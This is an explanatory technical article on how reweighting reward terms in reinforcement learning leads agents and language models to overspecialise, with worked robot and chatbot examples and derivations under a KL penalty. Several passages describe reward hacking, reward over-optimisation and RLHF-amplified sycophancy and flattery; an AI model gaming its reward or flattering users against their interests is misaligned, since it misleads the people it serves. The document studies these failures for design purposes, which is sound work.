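# Overspecialisation caused by reweighting reward terms in reinforcement learning

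## Reward terms, weights and what counts as overspecialisation

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. Designers usually want several things from the agent at once, so they score each one separately as a reward term, multiply each term by a weight and add up the results. Reweighting means changing the relative influence of the terms by altering a weight, adding a term or removing one. Overspecialisation occurs when reweighting leads the agent to pursue one rewarded behaviour beyond the level the designers want, at the expense of other things they value. For instance, a developer who gives a chatbot extra reward for brevity may end up with answers too short to be useful.

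### A robot with two reward terms

Suppose a robot delivers parcels inside a large office building, and its designers want it to be quick and to avoid hitting people and furniture. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, such as how fast to drive down a corridor, when to brake and whether to wait for a lift. Each action brings some reward, and the rewards from one run add up to the return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard definition, in which later rewards usually count for a little less than earlier ones. The same policy yields different returns on crowded and quiet days, so training aims for a high expected return, which is the average over everything that might happen under that policy.

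The robot earns one point for each delivery (the speed term) and loses one for each knock (the care term). With n terms the reward is

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wn·rn

where each r is a term and each w its weight. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe the same weighted sum as common practice in training language models. Averages of sums are sums of averages, so the expected return is also a weighted sum of what the policy earns on each term. The table gives invented figures for four policies, with the weight on care fixed at 1.

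| Policy | Deliveries per day | Knocks per day | Total at speed weight 1 | Total at speed weight 2 | Total at speed weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Steady | 80 | 10 | **70** | 150 | 230 |
| Brisk | 90 | 25 | 65 | **155** | 245 |
| Rushed | 100 | 50 | 50 | 150 | **250** |

The weights affect which policy is optimal only through their ratio. Doubling both weights doubles every policy's total reward and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both note that multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal. A speed weight of 2 with a care weight of 1 therefore gives the same optimal policies as a speed weight of 1 with a care weight of one half. Raising only the speed weight reduces the relative influence of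 care, and in a reward with ten terms it reduces the relative influence of all nine other terms.

Adding a reward term is also a form of reweighting, since a missing term is a term with weight zero. Suppose the designers keep both weights at 1 and add a point for every parcel that arrives on time, and the four policies make 10, 40, 60 and 90 on-time deliveries a day. The totals become 50, 110, 125 and 140. The rushed policy now wins, although the weight on care is unchanged. The ranking changes because the new term varies between policies, and a bonus that all four collected equally would not have changed it. OpenAI added a term in April 2025, when it included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the rewards for its model GPT-4o.

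The rule about ratios applies to the optimum, which a real training run may never reach. The absolute size of a reward can still affect how well an algorithm learns. Designers also seldom derive their rewards from theory. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% reported using trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

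### The same sum in a language model

For a language model, the policy is its probability distribution over responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Some signals are mechanical checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Others come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy's probabilities from moving away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the objective as the expected reward minus β times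 the KL divergence from the reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's weighted sum of rewards with the group's average. The difference, rescaled by the spread within the group, is the response's advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) presents this as the standard approach with several rewards and treats the KL penalty as optional.

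If the objective includes a KL penalty, the ratios between the reward weights no longer determine the optimum on their own. The penalty is another term in the sum, so doubling every reward weight while keeping the penalty's coefficient β fixed has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Scaling up all the rewards together therefore preserves their relative balance but lets the model move further from its starting point.

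Developers accept the weighted sum because the algorithm needs a single number per response. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that one number can represent correctness, format, fluency, safety and user preference only if someone first reduces them to such a sum, and warns that a single component could then dominate the update.

### Three outcomes of a reweighting

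Suppose the robot's designers find the steady policy too slow. They want about 90 deliveries a day and will accept up to 30 knocks.

If the designers raise the speed weight from 1 to 2, the brisk policy becomes the best one. The robot makes 90 deliveries, and knocks rise from 10 to 25. The designers had agreed to accept that loss of care, so this is an intended trade-off. A loss on one term is not by itself a sign of a fault. Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a language model that earned a length reward only when its answer was both short enough and correct. As they lowered the weight on that reward from 1.0 to 0.25, the share of overlong responses rose steadily, as it should when length counts for less.

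At a speed weight of 3, the robot makes 100 deliveries and 50 knocks. The ten deliveries beyond the designers' target of 90 are the overshoot. The twenty knocks beyond their limit make it a case of overspecialisation. Without the extra knocks, the extra deliveries would not have been a problem. *OrderGrad* (2026) reports a severe case in a language model. The baseline reward gave 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.2·L/Lmax, where L is the length of the response and Lmax the maximum length. The penalty was at most a fifth of the reward for a correct answer, yet the model trained with GRPO on this sum performed poorly and its output collapsed. The paper attributes such failures to interference from the length penalty, which can make responses degenerately short.

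A reweighting can also fail in the other direction, through failed emphasis, where the term that the designers meant to favour does not improve or gets worse. If the robot's speed weight is raised from 1 to 1.3, the steady policy still scores higher, by 94 to 92, so the robot's behaviour does not change. Liu and colleagues found failed emphasis when training a model on mathematics problems. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and cut the weight on a simple length limit, hoping to shift the model's effort towards correct answers. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong responses on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, changed by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO. It changed clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to the length limit being much easier to satisfy than the demand for correct answers, so that the model kept maximising it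 at almost any weight.

Failed emphasis matters here because when a weight seems to have no effect, designers are likely to raise it further. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that removes patterns in a simulated world and is penalised for side effects. As the penalty increased, it first made little difference, then worsened both safety and performance, and finally made the agent give up the task, which brought side effects close to zero.

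### Misweighting, reward hacking and over-optimisation

"Overspecialisation" is not a settled technical term in reinforcement learning. Some researchers use "specialization" for something deliberate and useful. In *SMOPD* (2026), each teacher model prioritises one reward, and a later stage merges what the teachers have learned into a single model. On a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the two teachers scored 5.500 and 5.522, and the merged model scored 5.646. The teachers' narrow focus did no harm here because the merging stage restored the balance. Specialisation becomes overspecialisation when the finished agent is narrower than its designers want.

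A misweighted reward contains the right terms in the wrong balance. The term "misweighting" comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which distinguishes it from using the wrong measure for a concept (average speed in place of commuting time) and from measuring over too small a range (motorways only, which pushes congestion into side streets). Misweighting does not always produce overspecialisation, which is a fault in the behaviour rather than in the reward. The paper tested four misweighted rewards, and in its main comparison, which varied model size, only the one that penalised self-driving cars too lightly for changing lanes led to a drop in the true reward. In a further test with the Atari game Riverraid, however, a reward that penalised jerky movement too lightly did harm once training had gone on long enough.

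In the narrow, everyday sense, reward hacking means getting a high score without the intended result. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and divides it loosely into exploiting a flawed reward and exploiting gaps or bugs in the environment. Overspecialisation need not involve reward hacking in the narrow sense. The rushed robot does deliver 100 parcels, whereas a robot that hacked its speed term might log parcels as delivered while they were still on board.

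Skalse and colleagues give a much wider formal definition. They treat the reward used in training as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true reward, and call the pair hackable if some policy has a higher value than another under the proxy but a lower value under the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot with a separate reward for each room. If all three rooms matter equally but the robot earns reward only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Wrong weights don't always make the pair hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, equal rewards never rank a worse set of rooms above a better one. If the last room is worth 3, they do, because the robot earns more for cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the most important one.

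That tolerance depends on the robot having only a few policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the agent can choose among all policies, including randomised ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy alike or one of them is constant. Almost any error in the balance of the weights therefore makes the proxy hackable in the formal sense. This means that a harmful improvement in the proxy exists, but not that training will find it, whereas overspecialisation concerns what training did find.

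Badly balanced weights and a flawed measure often act together. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible responses to one prompt. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and they score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on a spurious feature. With a weight of 0.6 on quality and 0.4 on the spurious feature, the totals are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst response wins, even though the untrained model would produce it only 2% of the time. Changing the weights to 0.62 and 0.38 makes the best response win, by 0.634 to 0.628, although the measure still rewards the spurious feature.

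Reward over-optimisation concerns how much a model is optimised against a given reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained language models against smaller imitations of it. As training went on, the gold score first rose and then fell, even though the reward used for training stayed the same. Reweighting changes the reward itself, but the two are connected because giving a term more weight increases the optimisation pressure on it. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to individual reward terms. Their "proxy point" is the value of a term beyond which a further increase lowers the quality of the output on a separate evaluation. It is the closest published concept to overshoot.

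### What overspecialisation is judged against

Neither the reweighted sum nor the old one can be used to identify overspecialisation. At a speed weight of 3, the rushed policy has the highest total, so a training run that finds it is a complete success by that measure. At equal weights, the brisk policy scores 65 and the steady one 70, so the old total falls even when the designers get exactly what they asked for. The robot was instead judged against the designers' figures of 90 deliveries and 30 knocks, which they had set without reference to any weights.

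Testing for overspecialisation therefore always means comparing the result with something other than the reweighted sum. In simulation this comparison can be exact, as when Pan and colleagues trained each agent on the proxy and evaluated it on a true reward they had written themselves. For language models nobody can write down the true objective, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises checking the finished system with human judgments kept out of training, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Researchers often use stand-ins instead, such as Gao and colleagues' gold model or Moskovitz and colleagues' average of several measures of text quality and variety. Stand-ins have their own faults, so findings that rely on them are weaker than findings from simulations with a known objective.

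Booth and colleagues show how far reward and success can diverge even in a small gridworld. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. Success is the number of time steps, out of 200, that the agent spends with its hunger satisfied. Also rewarding the agent for quenching its thirst can speed up learning. But if being hungry and not thirsty earns at least as much as having eaten, the agent can earn the maximum reward by walking to the water and drinking repeatedly, without ever eating. When the researchers asked 30 experts to design rewards for this world, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they had intended.

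## How the best policy changes when the weights change

The experts in that gridworld study misjudged which policy their rewards would make best. It is easiest to study how the best policy depends on the weights by assuming an agent that always finds the exact optimum, because this separates the effects of the weights from the effects of imperfect training.

### Policies as points on a chart

Each policy can be represented by a vector, which lists its expected return on each reward term. The parcel robot loses a point of care for each knock, so its four policies become (40, 0), (80, −10), (90, −25) and (100, −50). With two terms, these vectors can be plotted as points on a chart, with speed on one axis and care on the other.

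The robot could also toss a coin each morning to choose between two policies. Its average results would then lie on the straight line between their points. The attainable set contains the points of all policies, including those that randomise. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that this set is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, when there are finitely many states and actions. Each corner is the point of a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state.

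The weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner. A policy that follows one plan with probability p and another the rest of the time earns p times the first plan's weighted total plus (1 − p) times the second's, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. On the chart, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. The ratio of the weights sets the line's slope, so changing that ratio tilts the line. If the line slides towards higher totals, the last part of the attainable set it touches is a corner, or a whole edge if two corners tie.

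### Ranges and jumps

A small tilt usually leaves the line touching the same corner, so the best policy stays the same over a range of weights and then changes abruptly. With the robot's care weight fixed at 1, the best policy changes to the next faster one when the speed weight equals the extra knocks divided by the extra deliveries. Going from steady to brisk adds 15 knocks and 10 deliveries, so the switch comes at 1.5. Going from brisk to rushed adds 25 knocks and 10 deliveries, so it comes at 2.5. The steady policy is therefore best from 0.25 to 1.5, the brisk policy, which the designers want, from 1.5 to 2.5, and the rushed policy above that. A speed weight just below 1.5 leaves the steady policy in place, while one just above 2.5 causes overspecialisation by making the rushed policy best.

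The jump is not visible in the total reward. At a speed weight of 2.5, knocks double from 25 to 50, but the brisk and rushed policies both score 200, so the best total rises without a break. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best achievable value is always a continuous, convex and piecewise-linear function of the weights. For the robot, this function is made of straight segments that get steeper as the speed weight grows, and the slope of each segment is the number of deliveries under the policy that is best there.

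*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simple example of a jump in the best policy. An agent on a line earns c·x for being at position x. It should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative, so the best policy changes only when c crosses zero. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of rewards for language models, proves that an arbitrarily small change in reward can cause such a jump. The proof starts with two actions that tie for best and adds a tiny amount to the reward for one of them, which makes it the only optimal action. A policy that split its choices evenly between the two must now choose the favoured one every time to remain optimal. Without a tie, a small enough change in reward leaves the best policy the same. A KL penalty turns the jump into a gradual shift.

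Li and colleagues also show that neighbouring corners on the best trade-off surface almost always differ in the action taken in a single state, so little of the policy needs to change at a boundary. The effect on the returns can still be large if the agent visits that state often or if the action there determines what follows, as when the robot starts taking a crowded corridor instead of a quiet one. In a problem with many states, the corners may lie close together, in which case a slow increase in one weight would produce many small steps. A large increase crosses several boundaries at once, as when raising the robot's speed weight from 1 to 3 skipped the brisk policy.

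### What raising one weight guarantees

Raising one term's weight cannot lower that term's return at the optimum or raise the weighted total of the other terms, however the corners are arranged. This follows only from each optimal policy scoring at least as well as any alternative under its own weights.

Suppose the weight on one term rises from w to w + d, where d is positive and all other weights stay fixed. Let A be the return on that term under the old best policy, and B the weighted total of all the other terms. Let A′ and B′ be the same quantities under the new best policy. The old policy was optimal at the old weight, and the new one is optimal at the new weight:

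w·A + B ≥ w·A′ + B′

(w + d)·A′ + B′ ≥ (w + d)·A + B

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the common terms gives d·A′ ≥ d·A. Since d is positive, A′ is at least as large as A. Rearranging the first inequality gives B − B′ ≥ w·(A′ − A). If w is not negative, the right-hand side is at least zero, so B′ is no larger than B.

The second inequality also gives an upper bound on the loss, because it rearranges to B − B′ ≤ (w + d)·(A′ − A). The other terms therefore lose between w and w + d points for every point that the favoured term gains. When the robot's speed weight went from 1 to 3, it made 20 more deliveries and 40 more knocks, which is within the predicted range of 20 to 60 extra knocks.

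The guarantee applies only to the total of the other terms, so one of them may improve. Suppose that a robot has reward terms for speed, care and battery life, and can choose between two policies that score (5, 6, 2) and (7, 2, 3) on them. With all weights at 1, the first policy is better, with a total of 13 against 12. With the speed weight at 2, the second is better, with 19 against 18. Switching to it raises battery life from 2 to 3 but lowers care from 6 to 2. A designer who monitored only speed and battery life would see both improve and miss the fall in care.

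The result doesn't limit how far the favoured term rises, so it doesn't rule out overshoot. It does help to diagnose cases where raising a term's weight fails to improve that term, because an exact optimiser may leave the term unchanged but can't make it worse. This remains true with a KL penalty, since B can include any fixed penalty on the policy. The pattern-removing agent described earlier, whose safety got worse at moderate penalties, must therefore have trained imperfectly, unless the safety measure differed from the penalised side effects.

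### A switch caused by one reward out of three

*3-reward (or more) reward functions*, an appendix to Humphrys's doctoral thesis, shows how a policy can switch when one reward changes. The agent receives r1 for the best event, r2 for a good event and r3 otherwise, with r1 > r2 > r3. Each reward acts as the weight on one kind of event. The agent chooses between two actions. Action a brings r3 four times, then r1 once, then r2 forever. Action b brings r2 forever.

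Compared with b, action a loses r2 − r3 on each of the first four steps and gains r1 − r2 on the fifth. Action b is better when r1 is only slightly larger than r2, but a becomes better if r1 grows enough while r2 and r3 stay fixed. If r2 is 1, r3 is 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the switch comes when r1 reaches about 6.24. The best action is therefore still b after r1 rises from 2 to 6, but a further rise to 6.5 makes the agent give up five good events for a single best one.

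Such a switch could not happen in a task that never ends if there were only two levels of reward. Subtracting the lower reward from every step and rescaling the difference to 1 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the best policy depends only on which outcome has the higher reward. With a third level, the best policy also depends on how many good events are worth one best event, which determines whether the agent should wait.

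### A compromise that wins and one that never can

A policy can be worth having even if no choice of weights makes it best, unlike the policies discussed so far. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies. The first scores (10, 0), the second scores (0, 10) and the third is a compromise. Let the two weights add to 1. The table gives the totals for two versions of the compromise, only one of which is available at a time.

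| First weight | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | Compromise at (6, 6) | Compromise at (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A compromise at (6, 6) scores 6 whatever the weights. It beats both extremes, (10, 0) and (0, 10), when the first weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, so a designer who sets the weights roughly evenly gets balanced behaviour. A compromise at (4, 4) always scores 4, so no weights select it, because the better extreme always scores at least 5. In that case, moving the first weight from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the agent from (0, 10) to (10, 0), the largest possible change. No value in between would have given a compromise, though the designer may conclude that the weight was badly tuned.

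Yet (4, 4) can still be worth choosing, because neither extreme dominates it. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every term and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, the curve of possible trade-offs. If the front bulges outwards, as it does with (6, 6), every policy at its corners is best for some weights. If it has a dent, no weights make the policies inside the dent best. Researchers usually call the bulging shape convex and the dented one non-convex or concave.

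*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. But if its amounts are small enough, no pair of prices for the two minerals makes it the most profitable site, so maximising a weighted sum of the two amounts will never select it.

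Experiments also show that changing the weights can fail to find some policies on the front, although the front's shape may not be the only cause. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) used a version of Deep Sea Treasure with a concave front. In this standard test, a submarine can collect a small treasure nearby or a larger one further away. Agents trained with 11 different weight settings failed to cover the front, whereas a method that kept the two returns separate found most of the solutions. But agents that combined the terms with the Chebyshev function, which is non-linear, also missed solutions, and both they and the weighted-sum agents lost some that they had found earlier in training. In theory the Chebyshev function can select any policy on the front, so the learning process was probably responsible for some of the missed solutions.

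Even when suitable weights exist, they can be hard to find. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out that returns can depend on the weights in a highly non-linear way. In their work on avoiding side effects, finding a safe policy on some problems took much more time and effort with a single combined reward than with separate rewards.

### Randomising between the extremes

The standard reply to the problem of dents is to allow randomised policies. An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10) averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both terms. The dent disappears, and (4, 4) is no longer on the front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that when randomised policies are allowed, solving for every set of weights finds all the Pareto-optimal policies. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact to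 defend weighted sums.

The theorem guarantees that some weights make the coin toss optimal, but not that they make it the only optimum. When the first weight is exactly 0.5, the coin toss and both extremes all score 5. At 0.51 the best policy is again (10, 0). The designers would therefore have to specify the mixture separately. The mixture can be simple, since *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that an agent can reach any point on an edge between two neighbouring corners by randomising in at most one state. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes filling the gaps with either a carefully designed mixture of deterministic policies or extra concave terms in the reward.

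A more serious limit is that the coin toss balances only the average, and every episode still ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10). *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a medical treatment that trades a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients. The 2014 survey says that tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate in itself.

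Suppose the designers judge a result by the worse of its two scores. If they average each score across episodes and then take the worse average, the coin toss gets 5 and the compromise gets 4. If they take the worse score in each episode and then average, the coin toss gets 0 and the compromise still gets 4. The weighted sum can't be used to tell the coin toss from a policy that earns (5, 5) every time, because both get the same total. Similarly, a chatbot could hit a target for average length by making half its answers far too short and half far too long.

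An agent can balance two reward terms over an episode if it faces the same choice repeatedly. In an example from the survey, an agent chooses at every step between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the discount factor is above 0.5, alternating between the first two options gives a higher discounted total on both terms than always taking the third. A long episode then ends up roughly balanced, although no single step is. This is enough for a robot that alternates between two chores, but not for a task where the combination at a single moment can be dangerous.

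### Whether one number is enough

The limits of weighted sums are part of a wider dispute about whether a single reward number, or scalar, is an adequate basis for intelligent behaviour. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. It treats reward as a scalar, which "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". It argues that methods designed specifically for several objectives solve special cases, which a general solution to reward maximisation would also cover.

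The best evidence in "Reward is Enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Nobody gave it weights for attack and defence or for influence and territory, yet it learned to balance them. When only the final outcome matters, the value of each intermediate good depends on how much it contributes to that outcome.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that most tasks outside board games have no such single outcome. A self-driving car has to limit travel time, energy use and expected harm, and people disagree about the right balance. They note that a weighted sum cannot select policies in the concave parts of the front, and that some preferences have no scalar form. Their example is lexicographic ordering, in which any gain on the first objective outweighs every possible gain on the second. They also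 argue that vector rewards are more general than scalar ones, since a scalar reward is a vector with one entry.

The objection about concave regions holds whenever the agent must choose among deterministic policies, or when each episode must balance the objectives. The objection about lexicographic ordering matters less in practice for a finite problem, because the attainable set has finitely many corners and a large enough weight on the first objective makes the lexicographic choice the best one.

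Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no fixed rate of exchange can describe an animal's drives, because the value that the brain assigns to food rises with hunger. But Silver and colleagues count the body as part of the agent's environment. The reward can then depend on hunger, so a single scalar reward could still reflect the changing rate.

A reader responded to Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's essay in favour of multi-objective methods with a related objection, that any rule for turning a vector of rewards into one number is itself a single objective. The reader still saw value in keeping the terms separate, because people can inspect them and can change the rule for combining them while the agent is running. An agent that has seen only the combined reward has to learn again when the weights change.

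Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that a scalar reward can express a non-linear trade-off, such as maximising one term once another has reached a threshold. But the system must then track each term separately and reward the agent only at the end of the episode, so the agent gets feedback much less often. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from adding up fixed multiples of the terms at every step, rather than from using a single number.

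The two sides disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask whether maximising a reward would produce abilities such as perception and language, and suggest that many different rewards would produce them. They distinguish this from their co-author Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Bowling (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, examines Sutton's hypothesis using axioms about preferences. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that the hypothesis fails for some tasks if the reward may depend only on the agent's latest experience. Efficient algorithms can still determine whether a given task is expressible and, if it is, construct a suitable reward.

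Whether an agent is overspecialised depends less on its abilities than on the balance of its reward weights. Silver and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects and might learn to use tools, persuade people to help or build a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources to make paperclips. Both descriptions could be true of the same agent. It could become highly capable and still be an extreme case of overspecialisation, because its reward gives zero weight to everything except pebbles.

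## Gradual shifts, side traits and the point where more weight does harm

With a KL penalty, the best policy's probabilities shift slightly with even a small change in a weight, rather than jumping at a threshold. A short calculation gives the size and direction of this shift for any trait, including traits nobody meant to reward.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Consider a single prompt. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model writes response y, and let R(y) be its weighted sum of rewards, to which term j contributes w_j·r_j(y). Training seeks the policy π with the highest value of

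(average of R under π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, under π, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero if the two distributions match and positive if they differ. The best policy is

π_w(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a single reward term this becomes π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(w·r(y)/β), where ∝ means "proportional to".

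Substituting π_w into the objective shows why. For every policy π, the objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_w). The first term is the same for all policies, and the KL divergence cannot fall below zero, so the objective is highest when π equals π_w. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) and *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both build on this standard result.

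The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. If one response scores a point more than another on term j, raising w_j by β multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response against the other by about 2.72, regardless of their scores on the other terms. However rare some responses become, the set of possible responses stays the same as the reference model's.

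### How fast a trait changes

Let f be any measurable trait of a response, such as its length, the number of jokes in it or whether it agrees with the user. Taking the logarithm of π_w(y) and differentiating with respect to w_j gives

d log π_w(y) / dw_j = (r_j(y) − average of r_j) / β

A response therefore gains probability if it scores above the current average on term j, and loses probability if it scores below. Multiplying both sides by f(y)·π_w(y) and adding up over all responses gives the rate of change of the trait's average:

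d(average of f) / dw_j = Cov(f, r_j) / β

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to score higher on term j, and negative if they tend to score lower. It has to be calculated over the current policy's responses, so it changes as the weight changes.

If f is the term r_j itself, the covariance is the variance of r_j, which is never negative. This agrees with the earlier guarantee that raising a term's weight cannot lower that term at the optimum. The variance also gives the rate at which the term rises, so the term rises quickly while the model's responses still score differently on it and stops rising once they all score the same.

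If f is another reward term, it may rise or fall. When short answers also tend to be clear, more weight on brevity improves clarity too. The earlier result that the total of everything else cannot rise still holds, because under a KL penalty that total includes the penalty. All the reward terms can improve together while the model moves further from the reference model.

The trait may also be one that no reward term measures. If warm answers tend to contain more exclamation marks, a larger weight on warmth produces more of them, although no designer asked for this.

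Shapira and colleagues apply this reasoning to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. If each response either has a trait or lacks it, and a share p of the model's current responses have it, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between responses with and without the trait. When a model almost never agrees with false claims, p is close to zero, so a modest reward for agreement hardly changes how often the model agrees.

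They also prove an exact version for large changes, which compares the two groups' averages of exp(R/β) rather than of R. The exponential gives a few very high scores great influence, so a trait can shrink at a low weight and grow at a higher one. Suppose that responses correcting the user always score 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 4. Agreeing responses then have the lower average, 0.4 against 1. If 10% of the reference model's responses agree, the share falls to about 9% when w/β is 0.3 but rises to about 21% when w/β is 1. Anyone who tried only the lower weight would wrongly expect the higher one to reduce agreement too.

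To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a model write N ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The score gap predicted these changes even though it was measured on responses from a different model, which makes the result more convincing. However, the test changed only how responses were selected and did not retrain the model with different reward weights.

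### How a rare trait becomes common

The calculation is especially simple for a trait that adds a fixed amount u to a reward term. Assume that the rest of the reward has the same distribution among the reference model's responses with and without the trait. The remaining factors then cancel, and the odds of the trait become

p_new / (1 − p_new) = p_ref / (1 − p_ref) · exp(w·u/β)

The log-odds therefore rise by w·u/β. If the reference model shows the trait in 1% of its responses, that share rises to about 2.7% when w·u/β is 1, 6.9% when it is 2, and 36% when it is 4.

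Suppose a developer adds a reward for friendliness, and the reward model gives an extra 0.5 points to any answer with an emoji. With β at 0.1, the three figures correspond to weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Doubling the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the share of answers with an emoji by about 4 percentage points, and doubling it again raises the share by about 29. A tester who read 50 answers at each setting would expect an emoji in one or two at the lowest weight, three or four at the middle weight and about 18 at the highest.

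The trait's share grows slowly at first because its growth rate is p(1 − p)·u/β, which is about 25 times larger at a share of 50% than at 1%. The trait therefore looks harmless over a long range of weights and then spreads quickly, even though the rule for updating the odds stays the same. This resembles the jumps of an agent trained without a KL penalty, but the change is spread over a range of weights, which narrows as β gets smaller.

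A trait's starting share matters less than one might expect. A trait that appears once in a million responses reaches half of them when w·u/β is about 13.8, only three times the 4.6 required for a trait that starts at 1%.

### When extra weight starts to do harm

If the trait f is the true objective U, the average of U changes at the rate Cov(U, r_j)/β as the weight on term j increases. More weight helps as long as better responses tend to score higher on that term, and does harm once they tend to score lower.

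Suppose a user asks a chatbot for feedback on a poem. The chatbot can give a blunt reply, a warm but honest one or a flattering one. The only reward term is warmth, on which the replies score 0, 1 and 2. Their true values are 1, 2 and −1, and the reference model gives them with probabilities 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02. With β at 1, the optimum changes as follows.

| Weight on warmth | Blunt | Warm | Flattering | Average warmth | Average U | Cov(U, warmth) |
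|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 40.0% | 2.0% | 0.44 | 1.36 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 32.0% | 59.9% | 8.1% | 0.76 | **1.44** | −0.06 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 63.9% | 23.6% | 1.11 | 1.17 | −0.49 |
| 3 | 3.5% | 48.2% | 48.4% | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.75 |

Average U peaks at a weight of about 0.83, where the covariance is zero. Below that weight, adding more mainly replaces blunt replies with warm ones, which gains one point of U per reply. Above it, few blunt replies are left, so adding more mainly replaces warm replies with flattering ones, which loses three points per reply.

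Average warmth rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the problem. The share of warm replies, the kind the designers want, is also unreliable because it grows until the weight reaches about 1.7, roughly twice the best value. The designers could catch the problem in time only by tracking the flattering replies or U itself.

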